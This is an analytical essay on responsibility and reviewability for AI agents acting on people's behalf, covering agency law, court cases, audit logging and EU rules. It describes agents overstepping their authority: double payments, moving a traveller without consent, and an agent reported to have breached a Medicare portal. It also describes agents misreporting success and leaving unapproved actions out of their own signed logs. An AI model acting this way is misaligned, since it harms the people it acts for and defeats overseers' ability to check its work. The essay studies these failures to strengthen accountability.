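After the error, the agent should have opened the booking instead of paying again. If the booking shows the new date, the change went through. If it still shows the old date, the agent should wait as long as the airline's updates normally take, look for a confirmation email and then ask the airline. It should retry only if the airline confirms that nothing is pending or if it can reuse the same key.

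Since the agent has already retried the payment, it now has to find out how many times the airline charged Alice. Her card activity may not settle this, because one of two entries could be a temporary hold, and a second charge might not have appeared yet. The agent should tell Alice that her new date is confirmed, that it paid again after an error without checking, and that she may have paid twice. Saying only that the task is done would mislead her about the money. The agent also shouldn't try to cancel one of the payments on its own, since that might cancel the ticket.

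Ben's flight change is harder to handle because his permission expires at six. Suppose the agent submits the change at 5:58 and gets an error. At 6:05, the booking still shows the old date. Retrying now would change his flight without his consent, and the first request may still go through. The agent can only ask the airline to stop any pending change and tell Ben that it doesn't know which flight he is on. If checking a failed change takes twenty minutes, the agent should not have started after 5:40.

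## Bounded responsibility: who answers for what

When Alice's agent pays the airline twice or moves Ben against his will, someone has to deal with the result. Under bounded responsibility, each party answers only for what it accepted or controlled. This principle must be applied with some care because people use "responsible" to mean several different things.

### Four senses of responsibility

Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. His case raises four separate questions.

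- **Who caused the outcome?** The software did, since customers would have seen the right prices without its error.
- **Who is to blame for it?** The founder may deserve criticism if he skipped tests that a careful person would have run. If he ran them, perhaps nobody does.
- **Who is liable, meaning whom can the law make pay?** A court might not have held him to a price so low that the buyer must have noticed the mistake.
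- **Who has to put it right?** The founder took this on himself, whatever a court would have said.

The answers often differ. An insurer that pays for hail damage is liable for it but didn't cause it and isn't to blame.

Software can bear only causal responsibility. Blame requires someone who can understand the reasons against an act and answer for ignoring them, and it is doubtful at best that current systems can do this. Liability requires something to lose, and *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that software has neither assets nor bodily freedom. An agent can send Alice a refund, but the money belongs to someone else, and the agent itself owes her nothing if the refund isn't sent.

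If Alice tells a human assistant to spend no more than 200 euros, the limit also makes the assistant responsible for any excess. The same limit on an AI agent leaves nobody responsible for the excess until a rule or contract names a person or an organisation.

### A fee she approved, a fee she didn't, and a lost seat

Under agency law, authorised acts bind the principal, even if she dislikes how the delegate carried them out. A third party may also rely on an appearance of authority that the principal created. The delegate answers for exceeding his authority, and for his own torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud) even when he acts within it.

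Alice approved the 180-euro fee, so she owes it whether a person or a program pressed the button. If a human assistant carelessly overlooked a free change on the same page, Alice could claim the 180 euros from him, because he owes her reasonable care. She can't claim anything from software that makes the same mistake, and the company that provides it has often capped its liability in the terms she accepted.

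Suppose the fee rises to 900 euros after Alice has approved 180, and the agent pays it. If a human assistant had done this with the login and card she gave him, he would end up bearing the loss. The airline might reasonably have believed that he had her authority, in which case she would owe the airline the money and could recover the excess from him. If the airline had no good reason to believe this, the change would not bind her, and the airline would have to claim its loss from him.

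The dispute about appearances matters much more with an AI agent than with a solvent human assistant. With such an assistant, it mostly decides who has the trouble of pursuing him for the money. Nobody can claim from an AI agent, so whoever bears the loss at the start keeps bearing it unless the provider steps in.

Ben's seat is the worst case. Suppose the agent moves him to Saturday because his sister asked, and his old seat is gone. Alice had no authority over his ticket, so she couldn't give the agent any. A human assistant who did this carelessly might owe Ben compensation. If the assistant was Alice's employee, Alice might owe it too, because employers are vicariously liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even when the employers themselves are not at fault. People who hire an independent contractor usually aren't liable in this way.

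But vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, and strictly speaking software can't commit a tort. So Ben would have to show that Alice or the provider was careless, or that the product was defective. He agreed to none of this, and he probably has the least access to the evidence.

### Control, knowledge and acceptance

The rules break down because they end with a delegate who can pay. One way to replace him is to ask what each remaining party could do, knew and agreed to:

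1. It is fair to make someone answer for an outcome if she could have prevented it and could have foreseen it, or if she agreed beforehand to bear it.
2. The parties to a delegated act differ in what they can prevent, foresee and have agreed to bear.
3. So each should answer for the part that her control and knowledge, or her acceptance, covers.

A person is normally responsible for an outcome only if they could control it and knew about it. Alice could have stopped the 900-euro payment by blocking her card, but she didn't know the agent was about to make it. Someone who accepted a risk can be liable without control or knowledge, but acceptance alone doesn't make them blameworthy. The insurer, for example, has to cover hail damage, but nobody criticises it for the hail. Alice can accept a risk only for herself, and the same limit applies when she tries out an unproven agent.

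On this argument, the provider should bear the excess over 180 euros. Alice controlled what she approved, but the provider controlled whether the agent could pay a different amount, and price changes are easy to foresee. Alice would bear more of the excess if she had knowingly switched off the spending limit.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

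Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. Heyneman set the goal but didn't choose the means, so the developer or deployer may be liable if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

The result seems right, but the contractor comparison fits only part of the case because that rule concerns torts. Whether Heyneman owed the organisers a sponsorship fee depends on actual or apparent authority, and a contractor with apparent authority to sign binds the person who hired him. The argument from control is better suited to deciding whether the provider should reimburse Heyneman.

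### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would break the link between control and responsibility. A manufacturer normally answers for what its machine does because it determined how the machine behaves. If the machine changes its own behaviour through learning, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what it does. It would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias thought society had to give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

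AI agents fit his description fairly well. Nobody at the provider chose to move Ben to Saturday, and nobody could have predicted that particular act. But the legal scholar Anat Lior argues that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, and Yao accepts this as a reason to impose some duty of care. A provider knows that agents sometimes obey emails from outsiders, and it decides how much an agent can do before anyone checks. It can be to blame for those decisions even if it couldn't predict which email would cause trouble.

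Some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame because everyone took reasonable care, as happens with ordinary accidents. Matthias's argument is about whether it is just to hold people responsible, which matters most for blame. Society can still decide who has to compensate Ben. Yao notes, however, that knowing such failures are foreseeable doesn't tell a court how to divide the loss between several parties.

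### Many hands

Dividing the loss is hard because many people shape what an agent does. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many public officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for it. He called this "the problem of many hands."

The same is true of AI agents. In Ben's case, the company that trained the model may have rewarded helpfulness too heavily, the product's developer may have given the agent access to the whole booking, and Alice may have told it to sort things out without bothering her. Each can plausibly say the others' choices mattered more.

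Courts can handle this without finding a single culprit. Under comparative fault, they divide a loss according to how much each party's carelessness contributed. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the parties, who can then claim contributions from the rest. This suits Ben, who shouldn't have to work out how a model's training interacted with a developer's prompt before anyone pays him. It is less fair to a party with a small share of the fault if the others are bankrupt, so many legal systems limit it.

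### Moral crumple zones

When control is spread across a system, people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation.

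With AI agents, the user who clicked "Allow" is the person most likely to be blamed for something she hardly controlled. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved even a clearly dangerous command, so a provider should not treat such a click as proof that the user took responsibility. How much her approval counts should depend on what the prompt told her and what she could realistically have stopped. If Alice approved "Pay 900 euros", she should bear the cost, but if the prompt read "Allow payment tool?", most of the responsibility stays with whoever wrote it.

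Sometimes the nearest human is fairly blamed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The court sanctioned them. They could have looked the cases up, and checking sources is part of a lawyer's job. Yao agrees that lawyers who ignore clear warnings are mainly at fault, but would let some of the blame shift to the developer if the interface had presented invented cases as retrieved ones.

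### Ways to close the gaps

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. The law professor David Vladeck argued in 2014 that it may be the only stable rule for advanced AI, because such systems undermine the usual assumptions about principals and agents. Strict liability would help Ben, who would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless. It would also give the provider a reason to prevent harm in ways no court would think to require.

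Strict liability alone doesn't distinguish between a user who followed every instruction and one who switched off the safeguards. A defence that reduces the award when the user was at fault can make that distinction, but someone then still has to examine what each party did. Compulsory insurance spreads the cost, but Yao warns that it can make companies careless unless their liability depends on the safeguards they build.

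Another option is to assign responsibility in advance. A provider could promise to refund any payment above the amount the user approved, and the user could accept the cost of anything she approved after seeing an accurate prompt. Businesses already do this through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. These agreements are clear and easy to apply, but consumers seldom negotiate them, and they can't take away the rights of people who never signed. For example, Alice and the provider can agree on who reimburses whom, but they can't make Ben bear his own loss.

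Yao would instead assign responsibility afterwards from the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, messages and tool calls. A court would look at the harmful step and ask four questions:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting a third party, without confirmation?

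The 900-euro payment passes the first two tests, since Alice wanted the flight changed and paying the fee was a means to that. It fails the others if her approval capped the amount. Yao would treat this as an unauthorised means to an authorised end and ask who controlled the choice of means. Moving Ben for his sister serves a different aim, which the agent never put to Alice. Yao compares this to a "frolic", the legal term for an employee abandoning his work for business of his own. The employer is then no longer vicariously liable, and the employee answers for himself. Since software can't, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

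An advantage of the scheme is that it judges particular steps, so Alice can be responsible for the date and the provider for the amount. But it can be hard to tell a bad means from a new aim. For example, the agent might have moved Ben because it thought keeping everyone happy was part of Alice's task. The party most likely to be liable also usually controls the log, so Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging. A log's reliability depends on its design, and nobody has yet tested the framework against actual court decisions.

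### What courts and legislators have decided

The best-known ruling, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a small claim. According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But the policy published on the airline's web page didn't apply once travel was complete. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

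Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had been negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

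The decision rejects the claim that a company can leave blame with its software, but it settles little else. The tribunal in British Columbia hears small claims, and the law professor Steve Hedley, in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. The chatbot also only gave information and didn't act for anyone.

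California has since rejected the same excuse by statute. AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. Yao explains that they may not use the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Alice's provider couldn't defeat a claim in California just by saying that the agent had decided on its own to pay 900 euros. Ben would still have to show who owed him a duty, because the statute doesn't divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

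### Mobley v. Workday

A much larger case concerns whether a software company can itself be a legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's applicant-screening platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination. Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent* that the main federal law on employment discrimination covers both employers and "any agent" of an employer.

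In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let disparate impact claims proceed on this agency theory. Those claims allege that the screening disadvantaged protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, which would not make the spreadsheet's maker an agent.

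Chang supports this approach and calls the deciding factor "decisional weight". A company that supplies a list of candidates has none, while one whose software rejects people before any human sees their applications has a great deal. If recruiters are free to overrule a recommendation but almost never do, Chang would treat the recommendation like an automatic rejection. This also helps keep the recruiter from becoming a crumple zone, since a vendor couldn't avoid responsibility by having a recruiter click through its rankings.

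Agency normally requires the principal to control the agent, but employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch off features, override results or end the contract. Taken alone, this argument would make almost any supplier an agent of its customers, because they can end their contracts too. Whether a supplier counts as an agent therefore has to depend mainly on the test of decisional weight.

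Workday denies that it makes the decisions. Its spokesperson said customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). On 22 June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended suit, including claims under California law, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that this wasn't a ruling on the merits.

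The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let people with age-discrimination claims join the case, and more than 15,000 did. The plaintiffs asked for broader class status in September 2026 (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the group with age-discrimination claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin is due to hear arguments on class certification in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

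California acted before the outcome was known. Its October 2025 employment regulations, which Chang quotes, define an agent as any person who, on the employer's behalf, exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated decision system. The "person" here is the company that runs the system, so the definition puts responsibility on a party that can pay.

### Chains of sub-agents

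Alice's agent may pass the payment to another company's helper program, which may use a third company's service. In agency law, a delegate who appoints a subagent answers to the principal for what the subagent does. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that the subagent must also be liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the delegate's. Software can't be liable and doesn't reliably put the principal's interests first, so the paper concludes that the company providing the agent would have to take full responsibility for the agent's actions.

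"Full" is too strong if it covers Alice's own mistakes, such as typing the wrong date. But the basic rule is good for chains of delegation. A company that passes on a task should remain answerable for it to whoever gave the company the task, even though authority may shrink at each step.

Suppose Alice approves up to 180 euros for a fee, and her provider's agent asks another company's payment helper to pay it. The helper pays 900. Alice claims the excess from her provider, the only company she dealt with. The provider can recover that money from the helper's company if its agent passed on the 180-euro limit. Otherwise, the provider bears the loss. Each company has a reason to state its limits and choose its helpers carefully, and Alice doesn't need to know how many helpers were involved.

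The rule works less well for Ben, who has no contract with any of these companies. He needs to be able to claim from any of them whose carelessness contributed to the loss of his seat. There might also be no provider between Alice and the act, if she had downloaded an open model and run the agent on her own computer. Chang argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the publisher an agent of whoever deploys it. Alice would have chosen the tools and permissions herself, so she would answer for much more than someone using a commercial service, though she might be less able to pay.

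### What a person takes on by saying yes

People can be links in a chain too. Suppose the airline texts a confirmation code to Ben's spare phone, which he has left at his sister's house, and the agent asks her to read it out. If she agrees, she becomes responsible for doing that. She should read the numbers carefully and tell the agent if she can't find the phone, because it may be relying on her. She doesn't become responsible for the fee or for whether the agent picks the right flight.

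Her share of the responsibility can be greater because of what she knows. Yao cites a US rule on people who act together, from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, that can make someone liable for knowingly giving substantial help to another's breach of duty. If the agent tells her that Ben has agreed and she has no reason to doubt it, she does nothing wrong by reading out the code. But if she knows that he refused, she is helping to override him and should share the responsibility for his lost seat.

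The agent therefore has to tell her what the code is for. If it asks only for "the number on the screen", she has agreed only to read out a number, and nobody should later treat that as approval of the flight change. Similarly, when Ben agrees to a new date, he gives up his complaint about the date, but he doesn't agree to pay if the agent charges Alice twice.

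## Reviewability: establishing afterwards what was done and putting it right

Reviewability is the condition that lets people find out how Ben lost his seat, which they must do before deciding who should compensate him. The agent may have obeyed his sister's email, misread a date or followed an instruction that Alice has forgotten giving.

### Reviewability and its neighbours

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, developed the idea of reviewability for automated decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan. (This is Jatinder Singh, not the Singh who wrote on consent.) They consider a process reviewable if the people who run it keep technical and organisational records that let others assess the system, its context and its results.

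The model for reviewability is English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts generally examine how an official reached a decision, rather than whether it was the right one. They ask, for example, whether she considered the relevant information, ignored the irrelevant and avoided any appearance of bias. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, but a court can often find a decision unlawful without knowing exactly what the official was thinking. This approach suits AI models, whose inner workings are even harder to examine.

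Transparency is broader, since it covers any information an organisation makes available, and too much information can leave people no better informed. If Alice's provider sent Ben ten thousand pages of raw data, it would be very transparent, but he would be no closer to knowing why he is flying on Thursday. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them.

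An explanation of why a system produced a result often covers only the model, but the fault may lie elsewhere, for instance in a developer's decision to give the agent access to the whole booking. An agent's explanation of its own actions is also weak evidence. *Anumati* proposes that agents record, for each action, which clause of a service's terms they considered, what they decided and why. It calls this "proof of adherence", as opposed to proof that someone once clicked "accept". The record would help reviewers find mistakes, but the agent writes the reasons itself, and they may not be what produced the action.

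Reviewability depends on logging, which means recording events as they happen. But a log can leave out what a reviewer needs, often because nobody thought to record it. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

Contestability means that someone can challenge an act and get it corrected. A perfect record won't help Ben if nobody who reads it has the power to give him a seat. Mateescu argues that delegation needs contestability because an agent can follow its instructions consistently and still do something its user finds inappropriate. He is writing about users, and *Authorization Architectures* likewise gives the right to contest an act to the person who delegated it. But Ben needs that right at least as much as Alice does, because he had no chance to write the instructions.

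### What a reviewer needs

To judge a delegated act, a reviewer needs to see:

- the request, in the principal's own words, because a summary by the agent may already contain the misunderstanding
- the authority the agent relied on, with its limits and expiry time
- the consents, including the question each person answered
- the act itself, with its recipient and amount
- the effect, such as which seats the travellers now hold
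- at least one record that the agent did not write.

Designers can easily leave out the recipient and amount. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard on agent identity include the action an agent requests but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum without showing a reviewer whom the agent had emailed.

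Reviewers need the outside record because agents often report success when they have failed, and an agent's log contains only its own account of what it did.

### Six claims about agents, and how to check them

Companies that sell or use agents make claims about them, such as "every action is logged". Zhao calls a claim auditable when four things are settled before anyone reads the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide the claim (which must be obtainable and come from named writers), and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions, which are adapted from those that professional auditors check before they accept a job.

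Zhao applies it to six common claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Run records whose identifiers for the model, tools and controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | Each action with its details, matched in both directions with an independent record | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
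| A person approves every external transmission | A grant that a user approved and that covers the details of each transmission | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a checkpoint that another party can verify, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers, and whether the log is really tamper-proof |
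| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | Named versions, a repeatable run, and a comparison with a trivial method on each data source | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

On Zhao's own benchmark for spotting excessive permissions, a set of rules based on industry guidance scored 0.654 out of 1, only slightly above the 0.601 achieved by flagging every configuration.

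A hypothetical case from Zhao shows how an audit's verdict can depend on small differences between records. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim auditable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments in March, and to a policy requiring a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact file before the email is sent. For one email, the records from the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway all match, so it complied. For another, the user had clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server held no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim.

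A third email has no approval on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao judges this case "undecidable" because the approval may have existed. That seems right for the email, but a company shouldn't benefit from losing its own records. Zhao reports the loss as a separate failure.

### Why a signed log can still be incomplete

Companies often offer signed logs as proof of what an agent did. A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so an outside party who holds a copy of a later code can use it to detect changes to earlier entries.

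Neither technique can detect that the agent left an entry out of the log. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical and every signature is valid, so a check based only on the log must return the same verdict for both. Since "every email was approved" is true only in the first history, the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A mail gateway outside the agent's control would distinguish the two, because it would record three emails in the second.

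The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that nobody on the agent's side can alter it. Real gateways can have faults, and an agent may bypass them. Still, some evidence suggests that an outside record helps in practice. Zhao cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues, who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A log kept outside the software flagged all 28, while a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none. This is one small test with artificial faults, and Zhao hasn't yet tested the wider method.

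Two parties who share a record can rewrite it together, and their signatures will still match. *Anumati* suggests storing a code for each record in an outside ledger, which would expose later changes. The ledger wouldn't reveal an act that neither party recorded.

A general claim is much easier to disprove than to support. One unapproved payment refutes "Alice approved every payment", but a reviewer needs the complete list of payments from her bank to support that claim.

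### A sample record of the flight change

Suppose Alice wanted to move from Tuesday to Thursday, and Ben agreed provided the fee was at most 180 euros and the agent acted before six. A good record might look like the one below. Entries about the change share the reference FC-07 where the service allows it.

| Time | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Request from Alice's account: "Move our flight two days later, to Thursday" | Messaging service |
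| 14:20 | Alice approves a change to her ticket and one payment to the airline of up to 180 euros, valid until 18:00 | Permission server |
| 15:05 | Question to Ben, stating the new date, the fee and that nobody can recover the old seats | Email service |
| 15:10 | Ben's answer, with his two conditions | Email service |
| 16:41 | Final check: the fee is 180 euros and Ben has sent nothing new | Agent |
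| 16:42 | FC-07: change both tickets to Thursday, pay the airline 180 euros | Agent |
| 16:43 | FC-07: both tickets changed to Thursday, old seats released | Airline |
| 16:43 | One charge of 180 euros to the airline | Alice's bank |
| 16:45 | Report to Alice and Ben, with the date, the fee and the loss of the old seats | Email service |

If Alice later says she never agreed to a fee, the entry at 14:20 shows that someone signed in as Alice approved one. If Ben complains that he had withdrawn, the reviewer can compare the time of his message with 16:42. If Alice suspects a double payment, she can check her bank's full list of charges for the following days rather than only searching for FC-07, since a faulty second payment might not carry that reference.

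Mismatched records are informative too. If the bank recorded two charges but the agent's log shows only one payment, either the log is incomplete or something else used the card. The airline could help by looking up where the second payment came from.

The record doesn't show whether Alice pressured Ben by phone before he answered, or whether she read the screen before approving it. It also can't show that the agent told nobody else about the trip, unless every message had to pass through a service that kept its own log. Even with a complete record of events, someone still has to decide who should bear a loss.

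Ordinary users can't assemble all this themselves, so the provider should keep the references that connect the entries and give Alice and Ben copies of the parts that concern them. People who deal with a company's software can keep their own evidence too. Jake Moffatt, for example, had a screenshot of the Air Canada chatbot's answer.

### Who can start a review

Alice can start a review when she notices something odd on her bank statement, but Ben might not notice anything until he tries to check in on Tuesday. An affected party can't contest an act they don't know about, and an incident in Australia shows how long it can take to find out.

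On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of public models, had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

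OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

So the company whose agent had entered the agency's systems didn't notify the agency for twelve weeks, and the agency hadn't discovered the breach itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

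OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. That may well be true, but the finding comes from the company's review of its own agent. By Zhao's standard, someone would have to check it against the portal's logs. OpenAI did offer supporting evidence to the agency's security team.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. At the time, companies could decide whether to notify anyone. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make reporting compulsory in a bill due next year. Outside investigators also depend on someone coming forward. The federal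 police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A notice therefore has to reach a person who can act on it. For Ben, that means a message to an address he uses, with the change described in the first line, a way to object and the name of someone who can respond. Any deadline for objections should start when he could reasonably have read the message. He also shouldn't have to object through Alice, who may be the person he is complaining about.

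### What EU law offers

Under the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

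People can also demand access to their personal data and, for such decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that had led to a woman being refused a mobile phone contract. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough.

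The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions, mainly those that rely on high-risk systems in fields such as employment, credit and education. This right doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision reversed. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao notes that this duty starts in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for certain products, and that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

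Ben would get limited help from these laws. He can ask the airline for the data on his booking, but it normally has a month to answer, and the holiday may be over by then. Alice is probably exempt from the GDPR because she was arranging a private trip, though the companies involved are not. A new date for a holiday might not count as a significant enough effect, and ordinary travel booking isn't one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. His contract with the airline would probably help him more.

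### The privacy cost of full records

Records detailed enough to show what an agent did also reveal a lot about people's lives. To change one flight, Alice's agent may read her calendar, her messages with Ben and the sister's email. A log that copied all of it would contain medical appointments and family quarrels, some involving people who never agreed to use an agent. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may be of interest to police or surveillance programmes, and that a leak could do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable.

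A reviewer doesn't need most of this. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on access and on how long it is kept. In the email example, the gateway stores a short code computed from each attachment instead of the attachment. A reviewer who has the file can check that it is the one the agent sent, and someone who steals the log learns much less. Cobbe and colleagues would also log each access to the records, which discourages the people in charge from browsing them.

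Deciding how long to keep records is harder. The Medicare breach took about eight weeks to turn up in OpenAI's review, so a company that deleted everything after thirty days might have had no record of it. For a flight booking, it seems reasonable to keep the approvals, amounts and confirmations until the trip is over and the deadline for disputing card payments has passed. The text of the messages the agent read can be deleted much sooner, except where it contains someone's instruction or consent.

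### Whether later review can replace prior consent

Someone who has answered the agent's questions all day might propose that the agent instead act first, tell everyone what it did, and reverse anything they object to.

Reviewing actions afterwards lets the agent act faster, which matters when a cheap fare may disappear while it waits for Ben to wake up. People would also face fewer interruptions, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that the approvals they give beforehand are often poor. They would have better information too, since Ben can look at an actual itinerary instead of imagining one, and they could concentrate on the few results they dislike.

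Correcting an agent's actions afterwards can take much less time than asking permission first. Suppose an agent moves a hundred people's meetings by half an hour. Asking each person first would take a hundred minutes, at one minute each. If the agent doesn't ask, and only three people object and spend five minutes each moving the meeting back, the total is fifteen minutes.

But the three people who would have said no are the ones who lose those fifteen minutes. They have to notice the change, find out how to complain, and perhaps explain themselves to colleagues who have already adapted to the new time. Some will give up, so a low number of complaints may mean either that people were content or that complaining was too much trouble. Under later review, people who do nothing lose what they had, which they would have kept if their consent had been required first.

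Fewer actions can be reversed than an "undo" button suggests, too. A refund gives Alice her money back, but it doesn't restore a seat that the airline has sold to someone else. A reversible act can become permanent within hours because another person has relied on it. Disclosure is even harder to reverse. If an agent mentions Alice's hospital appointment in an email and Ben's sister reads it, deleting or correcting the email won't make her forget.

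A provider could lighten the burden by notifying people at once, letting them reverse the change with a single button and paying compensation automatically. This would make later review much fairer for small, reversible acts, but review still wouldn't be the same as consent. A neighbour who takes a bicycle without asking and returns it undamaged has still made a decision that belonged to the owner.

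When an act can wait, it also makes more sense to let the person object before the agent does it. The agent can hold an email for ten minutes or reserve a seat without paying, and tell the person what will happen next. Silence during that time isn't consent, but an objection then prevents the harm, so it doesn't have to be repaired afterwards.

### Ratification

In law, ratification is a principal's later approval of an act that someone did on her behalf without authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the act then has the same legal effect as if she had authorised it from the start. These rules concern human and corporate delegates, but they are a good guide to the effect Alice's "fine, thanks" should have.

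Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. If the agent reports only that it has changed the flight, Alice's thanks don't cover a second payment she hasn't heard about. But if she knows she lacks the details and says "I don't care what it cost", her approval does cover the payment, because she has accepted the risk of not knowing. Her approval is therefore worth little if the report was vague or false.

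She must also approve a transaction as a whole. She can't keep the Thursday seat and reject the 180-euro fee that paid for it. Her conduct can amount to approval, for instance if she could still cancel the new ticket for a full refund but keeps it. Taking the Thursday flight is much weaker evidence of approval if her old seat is gone and she has no other way to travel.

Alice can ratify only on her own behalf. Her approval can supply the authority the agent lacked over her ticket and money, but not Ben's consent, and under the Restatement it can't take away rights that others acquired before she gave it. Otherwise an agent could move anyone's seat and ask its own user to approve the move afterwards.

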